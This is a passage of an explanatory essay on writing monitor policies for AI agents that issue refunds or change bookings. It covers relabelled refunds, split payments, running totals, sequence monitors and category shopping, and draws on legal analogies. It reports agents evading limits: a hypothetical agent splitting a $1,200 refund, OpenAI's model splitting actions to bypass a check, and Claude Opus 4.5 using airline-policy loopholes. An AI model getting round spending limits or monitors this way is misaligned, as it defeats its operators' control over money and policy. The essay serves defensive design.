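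The test also catches labels that make a harmless action look forbidden. Suppose a customer has paid $700 towards one order and asks the company to put the money towards another. If the software calls the transfer a "refund and repayment", the monitor will block it. Describing the transfer by its effects shows that the rule doesn't apply, because no money leaves the company.

Adding "price corrections" to the rule would not be enough, because the agent could then call the payment a billing reversal, a loyalty payment, or something else. But only three of the agent's tools can send money to a customer. For each one, the rule's author can ask what the largest payment would do and whether the rule would stop it. This takes less imagination than guessing every synonym for "refund", and the author has to repeat it only when the agent gets a new tool or an existing one changes.

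### Telling a true correction from a renamed refund

Some new labels are accurate. If the shop charges a customer's card twice for a $900 laptop, repaying the second $900 is a correction, because the customer keeps the laptop and ends up paying the right price. A rule that treated every payment to a customer as a refund would make this customer wait for a manager to approve the return of money the shop should never have taken. The description "the company sends $900 to a customer" doesn't distinguish this case from the returned laptop, so a description by effects has to include what the customer was owed beforehand.

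The company's records can usually settle that. A true correction can't be larger than the overcharge, which is what the customer paid minus what they owed.

| Case | Customer paid | Price due | Overcharge | Company repays | Who has the laptop afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card charged twice | $1,800 | $900 | $900 | $900 | Customer |
| Wrong price at checkout | $900 | $849 | $51 | $51 | Customer |
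| Laptop returned | $900 | $900 | $0 | $900 | Company |
| Laptop returned after a wrong price at checkout | $900 | $849 | $51 | $900 | Company |

The first two payments are corrections, and the third is a refund under another name. The last payment, for $900, combines a $51 price correction with an $849 refund, which is well above the limit and needs approval. An agent could accurately report that the customer had been overcharged and still call a payment more than 17 times as large as the error a "correction".

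The policy's author still has to decide whether a genuine $900 correction needs approval. One could argue that it doesn't, because returning a customer's own money isn't the kind of payout the rule is meant to stop, or that it does, because a sum that large deserves a second look whatever the reason. Either answer works if the policy states it, so that the monitor doesn't have to infer it from the word "refund".

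Records help only if the agent can't change them. If the agent can edit the price on an order, it could change the laptop's price to $0, and the records would then show a $900 overcharge and a correction for the same amount. The evidence should therefore come from sources the agent can't write to, such as the card processor's list of charges and the shop's price list for the day of the sale. It should also date from before the complaint.

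Sometimes no such record exists. A customer may insist that an employee promised a lower price on the phone, and the only trace of the promise may be a note the agent wrote during the complaint. That note only repeats the customer's claim, which may well be true. Above $500, the agent should ask a manager, who can at least talk to the employee.

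## Task splitting: when each step is allowed and the result is not

Suppose the company's $500 limit now covers every payment that returns money to a customer, whatever the agent calls it. A customer sends back a $1,200 television. The agent asks to refund $1,200, and the monitor blocks the call because no manager has approved it. The agent then makes three $400 refunds over the next few minutes. Each is below $500, so the monitor allows all three, and the customer receives the full $1,200 without a manager's approval.

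All three payments are refunds, and the agent correctly records them as refunds. Describing each payment by its effects exposed the false price correction, but it doesn't help here, because a single $400 refund on a $1,200 television looks just like compensation for a scratched screen. The $50 cap on goodwill credits has the same weakness, since 18 credits of $50 come to $900.

### Why one action can't reveal a total

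The first and third refunds for the television are identical calls, with the same tool, order number and amount. The company wants the monitor to allow the first and block the third, but a monitor that receives only the call can't distinguish them. Allowing $400 refunds lets the agent refund the television in three parts, while blocking them makes every customer with a scratched screen wait for a manager. A more capable model would do no better, because the call doesn't include the earlier refunds.

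Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem either. At $100, the agent needs 12 payments instead of three, and every honest refund between $100 and $500 now goes to a manager. In general, n payments under a limit of L can total n × L, and a rule about single payments doesn't restrict n.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) express the same problem in terms of probability in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. The probability that a well-split plan is harmful looks close to zero given only one step, but approaches one given that step and everything before it.

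Rules about the sequence of steps also depend on history. If an agent must confirm a customer's identity before opening an order, the right verdict on opening the order depends on whether the agent has already done so. The airline agent's workaround also took two steps, cancelling and rebooking, although there was no amount to add up.

### A rolling 30-day total

For refunds, the obvious repair is to keep a running total for each customer:

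> A refund needs a manager's approval if it would bring the customer's refunds over the last 30 days above $500.

The monitor allows the first $400 for the television but blocks the second, which would bring the customer's total for the month to $800. The agent can then pay the customer at most another $100 that month without approval.

The total has to cover the previous 30 days, because a total per calendar month would allow $500 on 31 January and another $500 on 1 February. It has to include each refund from the moment the monitor allows it, since a card refund can take days to settle and the agent could send several in the meantime. It should leave out refunds that a manager has approved. Otherwise, after an approved refund of $1,200, even a $5 refund to that customer would go to a manager for the next 30 days.

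An agent could still refund the television by paying $500 on day 1, $500 on day 31 and $200 on day 61. Over a year, it could make 13 payments of $500 to one customer, totaling $6,500. A 90-day window would reduce that to five payments totaling $2,500. But an agent usually splits a refund to settle a complaint quickly, and waiting two months defeats that aim, so even the 30-day window removes most of the incentive.

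The limit on the total also delays honest customers. Someone who returns a $300 vacuum cleaner on 3 March and a $250 coffee machine on 20 March now has to wait for a manager's approval, although neither refund needed it before. Customers who buy the most, such as someone furnishing a new flat, are the most likely to reach the limit. A longer window would delay more of them.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a very similar rule in a simulated payment system with a daily limit of 500. Agents tried to exceed the limit by splitting transfers, or to change the limit itself. A check on single actions was 50% accurate for four of the five agent models. An AI judge's accuracy ranged from 43% to 100%, depending on the model it was judging. Software that tracked the cumulative amount and rejected any transfer that would exceed the limit was 100% accurate for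 all five models, with no false alarms. It took 0.44 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 15 seconds for the judge, though the 0.44 milliseconds covers only the logical calculation.

The scenario was small, and Wu and colleagues present it as an illustration. Software that adds up payments also, unsurprisingly, catches a total that is too high. The judge's uneven results are more useful to a policy author because they suggest that ordinary software should add up the payments and give the monitor the total.

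### Totals per customer, per order and per agent

The company could also keep a total for each order or for each agent. An order total needs no time window, because an order has a fixed price and the company can count every refund ever made on it. An agent total has to be much higher than the other two. If the agent handles 150 complaints a day and pays an average of $50 on each, its legitimate refunds come to $7,500, so the company might set the limit at $10,000 a day.

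The table compares these totals in five cases, with a limit of $500 per customer and per order. "Blocks" means the refund has to wait for a manager.

| Case | Per customer, over 30 days | Per order, with no time limit | Per agent, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three $400 refunds for the television within minutes | Blocks the second | Blocks the second | Allows all |
| The same three refunds, 30 days apart | Allows all | Blocks the second | Allows all |
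| A $300 vacuum cleaner and a $250 coffee machine from separate orders, both returned | Blocks the second: a false alarm | Allows both | Allows both |
| $400 on each of one customer's three orders, for faults that don't exist | Blocks the second | Allows all | Allows all |
| $400 to each of 50 customers in a day, for faults that don't exist | Allows all | Allows all | Blocks the 26th |

The order total fits the refund rule best. It catches the split television refund however long the agent waits, and it doesn't delay the customer with two genuine returns. It misses payments spread over several orders, so the company could add a customer total with a higher limit, perhaps $1,000. The agent total is too coarse to detect a split refund, but it limits the damage from schemes nobody has thought of. If the agent can pass work to other agents, they need to share one allowance, as in *Concordat*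 (2026), a framework that deducts whatever the second agent receives from the first agent's budget.

### How US law treats split transactions

Lawmakers and courts dealt with splitting long before AI agents existed, and they settled on different tests for it. US banks must report cash transactions over $10,000 to the government. A person who makes several smaller deposits to avoid the report commits an offence called structuring, even if each deposit would be legal by itself, as Federal Criminal Defense Advocates' *31 U.S. Code § 5324* explains. The statute, reproduced in GovInfo's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies to people who act "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements", so the offence depends on intent. A shop that deposits $9,000 every evening because it earned that much that day does nothing wrong, but someone who divides $18,000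 into two deposits to avoid the report can go to prison for up to five years, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*.

Federal purchasing rules apply to the total, and they ban agencies from splitting a purchase to stay below the threshold for simplified procedures. That threshold rose to $350,000 in October 2025, according to Aprio's *Major Updates to FAR Procurement Thresholds in 2025 and Going Forward*. The ban was long numbered 13.003(c)(2) and is now 13.001(c) in *FAR Overhaul*, the government's rewrite of the rules. Agencies began using the new text before formal rulemaking, and PubKGroup reports that the General Services Administration adopted it through a class deviation, an authorised departure from the existing regulation.

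The new clause forbids agencies from dividing requirements "merely to permit use of the procedures" when their combined value exceeds the threshold. The total value therefore determines whether the rule applies, although "merely" leaves some room for argument about motive. The total is calculated for each requirement, meaning what the agency needs, not for each month or supplier. If a laboratory needs $600,000 of custom-built test equipment, that is one requirement even if the agency buys it in two purchases of $300,000. For the refund agent, the nearest equivalent is the total refunded on each order.

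Under the step transaction doctrine, a tax court can treat formally separate steps as one transaction and look at the end result. The Tax Adviser quotes the US Tax Court's comparison with a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only for the tax advantage. The court may ignore the stops. Courts have used three tests to decide when to combine steps. Under the end-result test, they combine steps that were parts of a single plan to reach a particular outcome, so intent still plays some part. Under the interdependence test, they combine steps if one would have been "fruitless" without the others, as Wood LLP puts it, and the time between the steps also matters. Courts seldom use the third test, which requires a binding commitment to complete the later steps.

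The doctrine has limits. In the United States Tax Court case *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, the tax authority wanted to treat the transfers of three parcels of land as one transaction. The court refused because the buyer could have bought any one parcel without the others.

The interdependence test works well for refunds. A customer who has returned a $1,200 television and received only $400 is still owed money, so the first payment makes little sense without the other two. The refund for the vacuum cleaner makes sense whether or not the customer also returns the coffee machine.

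| Legal rule | What is decisive | Three $400 refunds for the television | Refunds for the vacuum cleaner and the coffee machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structuring | Intent | Caught only if the agent split the refund to avoid approval | Not caught |
| Purchase splitting | The total for one requirement, and to some extent the motive | Caught, if avoiding approval was the only reason for the split | Not caught, because these are two separate returns |
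| Step transaction | The end result | Caught, because the payments amount to one $1,200 refund | Not caught, because each refund makes sense alone |

Intent is a poor condition for a monitor policy. The agent may have tried $400 because $1,200 produced an error, with no plan to avoid approval, but even then the company would lose control of the money. Intent still has some value as evidence. A blocked request for $1,200 followed within minutes by three requests for $400 deserves a closer look, whatever the agent's reasons. But the policy should let the monitor block the second $400 payment without proof of intent.

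### Monitors that read the whole sequence

A running total works because the company knows in advance what to add up. For rules about the order of actions, it can write the required sequence in a formal language and have software enforce it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, Agent-C, that does this for simulated shop and airline agents. It checks each proposed tool call against earlier calls and makes the agent try again if the call would break a rule.

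DynaGuard, a monitor that takes a company's own rules as input, let an agent open a customer's order before confirming who was asking. With Agent-C, compliance rose to 100%, from 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5, and both models also completed slightly more tasks. With an open model, tasks took about 44% longer than they did without any guard. Agent-C guarantees compliance only with the formal version of the policy, so an agent can still use any gap in that version.

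Other harmful sequences are too varied to list in advance, so the monitor has to read the record and judge where the steps are leading. Pramod and colleagues tested such monitors on part of a collection of about 6,200 simulated records. In that part, a user splits a harmful request into three to 13 innocent-looking ones, which come from *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLM Agents with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). The table gives results for one model, Gemma 4 26B, at a false-alarm rate of no more than 10%. A flag is well timed if the monitor's first alarm comes after the agent has committed to something harmful and no later than the action that completes the task.

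| What the monitor judges | Split tasks flagged | Split tasks flagged at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, by itself | 78% | 33% |
| All the requests so far, taken together | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, in the light of the whole conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotations that the model first extracts from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Monitors that read the whole conversation caught many more split tasks, but at best half of their first flags were well timed, and nearly all the others came too early. A refund monitor that made this mistake would block the first $400 in case more followed, and the customer with the scratched screen would have to wait. The timing figures are somewhat optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the alarm threshold using the test data.

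Many monitors also reacted to the request instead of the agent's conduct. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors meant to judge its actions still flagged 28 to 48% of the conversations on most models.

In these tests the user split the task, and the goals were crimes such as stealing passwords, so the rates don't apply to an agent that splits its own payments. Pramod and colleagues cite a closer case from Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026), in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Only a monitor that tracked suspicion as it built up caught the agent, and showing monitors more of the history was not enough.

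Reading everything can be expensive. In a conversation of 50 equally long messages, a monitor that starts again from the beginning after every new message reads 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 messages, compared with 50 if it reads each one once. Checking only before a payment would cut this sharply. A cheap model may also be enough. Chen and colleagues reported good results from inexpensive models, and Pramod and colleagues found that even a model with two billion parameters, tiny by current standards, could usually tell split tasks from harmless ones if it read the whole conversation.

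A monitor that keeps a short memory instead of the full record has less to read but can lose early clues. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that updated a fixed-size memory after each step, and its safety score fell from 78% to 55% as the records grew longer. The paper's own system, which compresses the complete record and then reads the compressed version alongside the original, fell only from 79% to 76%. But that system judges the record as a whole, while a refund monitor has to decide before the next payment goes out. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that one specialised monitor was better than the model it was built from at judging complete records, but worse at judging single steps.

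Summaries can cover a much longer period. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a system at Anthropic that summarises each interaction and then summarises those summaries, usually for one user at a time. The paper gives the example of a request to click a button on a website, which could be part of an ordinary software test or of a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Only the pattern over many requests distinguishes the two. Human reviewers judged 96% of the first-level summaries accurate enough to assess harm, and 98% complete enough.

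This method could expose an agent that pays the same customer $500 every month, but only after some of the money has gone. It is also too unreliable to use alone. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), monitors averaged 77% accuracy, and summarising in stages improved that by up to 13%.

### OpenAI's change of approach

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks got around a security check by splitting up what the check looked for, and openly said that it was doing so. Because of this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused its staff's access to the model. It concluded that checking whether each action is allowed is not enough for a model that may work for days or weeks, and that someone also has to ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" For example, a monitor that checks only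 whether each refund is allowed would approve three $400 refunds that add up to an unapproved payment of $1,200.

OpenAI then added a monitor that reads everything the model has done so far in the session and looks for signs that it is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. To test it, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI published no rates, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the reruns. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt less often.

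A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that a broader monitoring system would use roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Simple detectors run all the time and pass anything suspicious to systems that use more computing power and examine the full sequence. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. That may be soon enough to stop a long training run, but the refund agent paid out $1,200 in a few minutes. The company using that agent therefore needs to check its running total before each payment, and can use the slower review of whole sequences to look for splits that the total doesn't cover.

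## Category shopping: when a case is moved to where the rule is lenient

A running total that counts only refunds leaves out other compensation, such as goodwill credits. Under the company's original rule, these credits are not refunds, so the agent can settle the complaint about the $900 laptop with a $900 credit, and the customer's refund total stays at zero.

This payment is recorded accurately, unlike the false price correction, which was a refund under the wrong name. The agent used the tool for goodwill credits, and the payment appears as a goodwill credit. But the agent has moved the case from a category with a strict rule to one with hardly any rule.

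### When a switch pays

Category shopping is worthwhile only when two categories could plausibly fit the same case, the policy treats them differently, and the agent gains more by switching than it loses.

The refund rule meets both. Only refunds need approval, and switching to a credit takes the agent one tool call and leaves the customer almost as well off, because customers can withdraw their credits as cash.

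| Switch | Does the policy treat the two differently? | What the switch costs | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a $900 refund to a $900 goodwill credit | Yes. Only the refund needs approval. | One tool call, and the customer has to withdraw the money. | Yes |
| From a $900 card refund to a $900 refund by bank transfer | No. Both need approval. | One tool call. | No |
| From a $900 refund to a $900 warranty payment, which needs a workshop's report instead of a manager | Yes | The laptop spends a week in a workshop, which has to find a fault. | Only if the laptop is faulty |

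A policy author can remove either condition. A $50 cap on credits removes the difference in treatment above $50. Limiting credits to purchases in the shop makes the switch less attractive to someone who wants the money back. Both changes also hurt honest customers. Someone who deserves a $200 credit as an apology would get only $50 under the first change and a voucher under the second.

### How the airline agent changed flights it was not supposed to change

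In τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 acted as an airline agent and was required to refuse changes to basic economy bookings, the cheapest kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes two loopholes that the model used instead of refusing, one of which was to cancel the booking and make a new one.

The other loophole was that basic economy passengers, who couldn't change flights, could move to a higher cabin, where flight changes were allowed. The model therefore upgraded the customer, changed the flight, and sometimes downgraded the customer again. In its reasoning, it wrote "Wait—this could be a solution!" and then concluded that the upgrade and the flight change were both within policy. The behaviour persisted across several versions that Anthropic evaluated.

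Suppose the original basic economy ticket cost $120 and an economy seat on the same flight costs $180. The customer pays $60 to upgrade and can then change flights. If the airline refunds the $60 when the customer downgrades, the customer has moved to a different flight in basic economy for free.

Cancelling within the rules was harder. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) printed the airline's full policy with the original version of the test. Any passenger could cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline had cancelled the flight. Otherwise, basic economy and economy passengers needed travel insurance and a reason it covered, while business passengers could always cancel. The booking software didn't enforce these rules, so the agent could cancel a three-day-old basic economy booking without insurance. That would openly violate the policy, though, and a loophole could only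 use cancellations the policy permitted.

The same text allows another route, upgrading from basic economy to business and then cancelling. If the airline refunds the whole fare, a passenger with a $120 ticket that can't be cancelled could pay $400 for the upgrade, cancel, and get $520 back.

Anthropic's evidence that sympathy for customers drove the behaviour is the model's written reasoning, which suggests this cause but doesn't prove it. The test scores are at least consistent with it, since using the loopholes benefited the customer and lowered the model's score.

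The policy also gave a sympathetic agent few alternatives. In the version Yao and colleagues printed, the agent had to deny requests that broke the policy, and it could transfer a customer to a person only when the request was outside the scope of its actions. A bereaved passenger with a basic economy ticket had no clear way to ask a human for an exception. An airline that wants its agent to refuse such changes could let the agent refer hardship cases to a supervisor, so that it can offer help without using a loophole.

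Anthropic stopped the model from exploiting the loopholes by adding language stating that the policy was meant to prevent any path to a modification, including indirect ones. Anthropic published no rates for this test, but the result suggests that the model was not set on defeating the airline's purpose, because it complied once that purpose was explicit.

The new wording could also block something harmless. Yao and colleagues give an example of correct behaviour in which a passenger asks to change a basic economy booking less than 24 hours old. The agent explains that it can't change the booking but offers to cancel it and book another flight. Read literally, a ban on any path to a modification would prevent this, and a passenger who noticed the wrong date an hour after booking would be stuck with it.

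### Why the corrected scores don't measure the loopholes

Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline test and submitted its fixes to the benchmark's developers. All three models for which it reports results did better on the corrected version.

| Model | Original airline test | Corrected airline test | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
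| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

The correction also fixed several other faults in the tasks and their grading, and Anthropic doesn't break the gain down, so the 17.7% figure can't be read as the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole. Claude Opus 4.1's score rose almost as much, although Anthropic reports no loophole-finding by that model.

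Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited the original test in *SABER*, found many faults unrelated to loopholes and produced a separate correction. In some tasks the answer key charged for bags that should have been free, used the wrong gift card or booked the wrong passengers. The instructions for 31 of the 50 tasks lacked necessary detail. They estimate that such problems limited scores to about 70%, and found that the problems persisted in τ²-bench. Two of Anthropic's models scored almost exactly that on the uncorrected test. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, part of a public leaderboard for AI agents, describes a cleaned version that keeps only 26 of the 50 original tasks.

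Anthropic advises against using the airline test to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy. The case is good evidence that a model can find these routes unprompted, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Was it a failure, a legitimate solution or a gap?

The benchmark scored the cabin upgrade as a failure. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, called the same route "insightful (and legitimate)" and presented it as the kind of creative problem solving that customers value, but said that in other contexts a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking. The system card for the same model described the behaviour less favourably, as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions.

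The benchmark's answer is easy to defend from the policy. Whoever barred changes to basic economy bookings presumably wanted fewer such changes, and the ban achieves little if an agent can get round it in two steps. The policy that Yao and colleagues printed also told the agent not to volunteer procedures that neither the customer nor the tools had provided, which counts against offering an upgrade to a customer who asked only for a different flight. But in their own example the agent itself proposes cancelling and rebooking, which undermines this last argument.

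The best argument for calling the upgrade legitimate is that the passenger pays for it. Anyone who pays the economy fare can change flights, so on this view the rule puts a price on flexibility, and the airline has no reason to object when a customer pays it. American Airlines generally doesn't allow changes to basic economy fares, but its *Basic Economy* page offers same-day flight changes and paid cabin upgrades from 24 hours before departure. A ban on changes can therefore coexist with paid exceptions, but this doesn't show that the simulated airline intended any.

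Cuadron and colleagues also accept the upgrade. In one corrected task, they treat upgrading a basic economy ticket before changing the flight as a policy requirement. In another, a passenger who wants to cancel has to upgrade to business first. The printed policy permits that sequence but does not require it.

The system card's reading explains why both sides have a case. The policy allows upgrades and lets economy passengers change flights, so the agent broke no written rule. But a passenger who held a basic economy ticket still ended up with a changed flight, which one of the rules seems designed to prevent. Anthropic's advice follows from this case. A company that wants to prevent an outcome should say so in its policy, because a rule against one method leaves the others open. The effect of the added wording supports that advice.

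Much of the dispute can be settled by checking whether the passenger stays in economy. A passenger who pays $60 and flies in economy has bought what other economy passengers buy, including a free checked bag under the printed policy. In that case the announcement's argument is stronger, unless the airline explicitly wants no changes at any price. If the agent downgrades the passenger again and the airline refunds the $60, the passenger has paid nothing for the flexibility and used the economy ticket only to get past the rule. The argument from price then fails, and "gap" is the right description.

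### Ford's vans with temporary seats

Import duties depend on the category of the goods, so customs law has a long record of such disputes. One of the clearest was over the Transit Connect, a small van that Ford built in Turkey and sold in the United States. The duty was 25% on cargo vans and 2.5% on passenger vehicles, so the lower rate would save $4,500 on a $20,000 van.

Customers ordered cargo vans, but Ford shipped them with a second row of seats, declared them as passenger vehicles, and had a subcontractor remove the seats after customs clearance but before the vans left the port. Import specialists in Baltimore noticed the conversions, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *HQ H220856* (2013), and the agency applied the 25% duty.

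Ford sued, and the Court of International Trade ruled in its favour in *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2017). The court judged the vans as they were on arrival, with rear seats, seat belts and child locks, and considered the later removal immaterial. It regarded Ford's practice as legitimate tariff engineering, which means designing goods to qualify for a lower duty.

The appeals court reversed that decision in June 2019 in *Ford Motor Company v. United States*, with Wallach (2019) writing the opinion. The court focused on the definition of the cheaper category, vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons". "Designed" implies an intention, so the court had to consider what Ford meant the vans to do. The chassis and engine suggested a passenger car, but the seats did not. They had cheaper fabric and no headrests, and removing one took less than a minute. Before anyone had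 ordered or built the vans, Ford had signed a contract to have every second-row seat removed and discarded. Its brochures also advertised the vans for cargo.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2020, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* page. The Chamber had urged the Court to take it, arguing that the ruling departed from settled principles of tariff classification. In March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle claims that it had misclassified vans and understated the value of some. The settlement resolved allegations only, with no determination of liability, according to the Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*. UPI (2024) put the number of imported vehicles at more than 160,000.

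Ford lost because of two words in the tariff, "principally designed". The government had also argued that the seats were a "disguise or artifice", which might have led to a broader rule against sham categories, but the court left that question open. An earlier case shows how much the wording mattered. The tariff category covered bicycles "not designed for use with" wide tyres, and an importer wanted customs to consider that the manufacturer had intended its bicycles for narrow ones. The court refused to let that intention decide the case, because the bicycles could take wide tyres.

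The rule "Goodwill credits are not refunds" is more like a tariff that covers "vans with rear seats", because it gives a monitor no reason to consider what the $900 is for. If the policy described a goodwill credit as a sum paid mainly to apologise for poor service, the monitor could compare the payment with the complaint and see that the customer had returned a $900 laptop and asked for a refund.

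The appeals court also kept the old principle that customs officers classify goods in the condition they arrive in. It inferred Ford's intentions from plans Ford had made before the import. An auditor of the refund agent can do much the same by looking at what the customer wanted, and what the agent first tried, before it chose the credit tool.

### Warning signs

A policy author can look for three signs of category shopping in the agent's records: the case spends very little time in the lenient category, the switch has no other use, or somebody later reverses it.

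| Case | Short time in the category | No other use for the switch | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $900 credit for a returned laptop, withdrawn the same day | Yes | Yes, as the customer wanted the price back | Yes, the credit becomes cash |
| An upgrade, a flight change and a downgrade | Yes, perhaps seconds | Yes | Yes |
| An upgrade and a flight change, after which the passenger flies in economy | No | No, the passenger gets a free bag and a different cabin | No |
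| Ford's passenger vans | Yes, until they left the port | Yes, nobody ever used the seats | Yes |
| A $30 credit for a late parcel, withdrawn the same day | Yes | No, it is an apology | Yes |

The $30 credit shows why speed and reversal aren't enough. Customers can withdraw a genuine apology payment at once, and most probably would. Whether the switch had another use is usually the most informative sign, but it also takes the most judgement to assess.

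Some signs also appear too late for the monitor to use. When the agent asks to grant the $900 credit, nobody has withdrawn it yet, so the monitor can't check how long it lasts. It can check that the customer returned a laptop and that it just blocked a $900 refund on the same order. In the airline case, the monitor can block the downgrade itself. If it blocks downgrades soon after a flight change, the passenger has to pay the economy fare for the change, which is roughly the bargain that the launch announcement defended.

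### Two remedies, and the customers who pay for them

One remedy is to set the category at the first request and keep it until the case closes. The customer sent back a laptop and wanted $900, so the case remains a refund whichever tool the agent uses. For the airline, the rule would depend on the cabin booked when the passenger first asked for a different flight. Passengers who had upgraded earlier for their own reasons could still change flights.

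This remedy is hard on people who start with the wrong word. A customer whose card the shop charged twice may well write "I want a refund of $900", and if that wording fixes the category, a genuine correction has to wait for a manager. The company can avoid some of these delays by fixing the category from the facts, such as a returned laptop or a double charge, and not from the customer's wording. The remedy also burdens the passenger who asks about a change, hears that economy tickets allow changes, and would happily pay to fly in economy.

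Classifying cases at a fixed moment also lets people prepare for that moment. Customs classified the vans on arrival, when they still had seats. Similarly, an agent could ask a customer whether a goodwill credit would be enough before it records any request, so that the case starts in the lenient category. The company should therefore take the first request from the customer's own message, not the agent's summary.

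The other remedy is to apply the stricter of the two rules after a case switches categories, so that nobody has to decide which category is correct. A credit issued instead of a refund would need approval whenever the refund would have needed it. An upgraded booking would remain subject to the ban on flight changes for a period, perhaps 24 hours, which would stop an agent from upgrading the booking and changing the flight in one conversation.

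The burden here falls on customers who switch for good reasons and then need what the new category offers. Suppose a passenger upgrades at noon for the extra bag and learns at three o'clock that her father is in hospital. She has paid the economy fare but can't change her flight, though other economy passengers can. American Airlines starts selling paid upgrades 24 hours before departure, so a 24-hour restriction there would last until such a passenger's flight left. A shorter restriction would help her but would also make it easier for an agent to wait until it ended.

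Neither remedy requires the monitor to examine every step, because a switch of category is always a step that changes something, such as a booking or an order. In tests by Cuadron and colleagues, only about 14 to 18% of an agent's steps made such changes, and the rest gathered information.

The stricter rule also does less harm if it applies only when the switch would deliver what the monitor just refused, meaning a similar sum to the same customer for the same order. While the $900 refund waits for a manager, the agent could still grant a $30 credit for the delay, but a $900 credit would have to wait for the manager too.

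## Choosing how far the monitor may look beyond the wording

A cap on credits, a running total and a rule about switching categories each block a route that the policy's author has already thought of. The company could also let the monitor check every payment against the purpose of the refund rule, which is to prevent large payouts without a person's consent. The monitor might then block routes that nobody had listed, but it might also misjudge what the company wants and block acceptable payments.

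Before drafting the rest of the policy, the author has to decide how far the monitor may look beyond the wording. The monitor can apply only the words, or it can use purposive reading, which means judging a case by the policy's purpose as well as its words. Lawyers call the first approach textualism and the second purposivism, and have long argued about them. The author can also mix the two.

### Hart's park and Fuller's truck

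The standard example comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), by the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A rule forbids vehicles in a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it's unclear whether roller skates or a toy car count. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a fringe of doubtful cases. A judge can simply apply the word to cases in the core, but needs some other ground, such as the rule's aim, to decide those in the fringe.

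Lon Fuller replied the same year in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that easy cases look easy only because the reader already has a rough idea of what the rule is for. He also imagined a ban on sleeping in railway stations. Read literally, it applies to a passenger who has nodded off upright on a bench while waiting for a late train, but not to a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow and hasn't fallen asleep yet.

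An author could follow Hart and tell the monitor to consider purpose only when the wording is unclear. That would help with price corrections, since people can reasonably disagree about whether one counts as a refund. But it would not stop the $900 goodwill credit. The policy clearly exempts goodwill credits by name, so the monitor would never consider the purpose. Only a monitor that considers purpose from the start, as Fuller did, would stop that payment.

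### The case for applying only the words

A verdict based only on the policy's wording is easy to check. If the policy requires approval for refunds above $500, any auditor can look in the log for the amount and the approval and reach the same verdict. Staff can also predict what the monitor will do, and two customers with the same claim get the same treatment even if the agent makes one sound more deserving.

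A post on the blog Overcoming Bias imagines a society whose only law is "do the right thing", where a judge or jury decides afterwards whether someone's actions were unusually bad. Such a system would be noisy, expensive and corruptible, so people agree on more specific rules in advance. An agent can't bribe a monitor, but it can persuade one through its notes, and it has more ways to do so when the monitor may weigh more considerations.

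Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard, compared the costs of rules and standards in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit, sets out in advance what is allowed, while a standard, such as "drive carefully", leaves that to whoever judges the case. Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so a rule is cheaper overall when the same situation comes up often. Suppose it takes $600 of staff time to write a rule for when an exchange of goods needs approval, and $6 of a manager's time to judge each exchange without one. The rule is cheaper if there are more than 100 exchanges.

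An AI monitor changes this calculation because it can apply a standard for very little money. If applying the standard costs one cent more per exchange than applying a fixed rule, the company would need 60,000 exchanges to recover the $600. This favours the standard only if the monitor applies it well. One extra wrong verdict per hundred exchanges, at $10 each to correct, would add ten cents per exchange and lower the break-even point to about 5,500 exchanges.

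Reading a policy literally is also not entirely neutral. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a language research paper that partly covers legal interpretation, reports that scholars dispute whether textualism, which interprets laws by their wording, is objective. Even the phrase "refunds above $500" needs interpretation, because it doesn't determine whether a customer who gets back $495 for a camera and $25 for postage has received one refund of $520 or two smaller ones.

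### The case for applying the purpose

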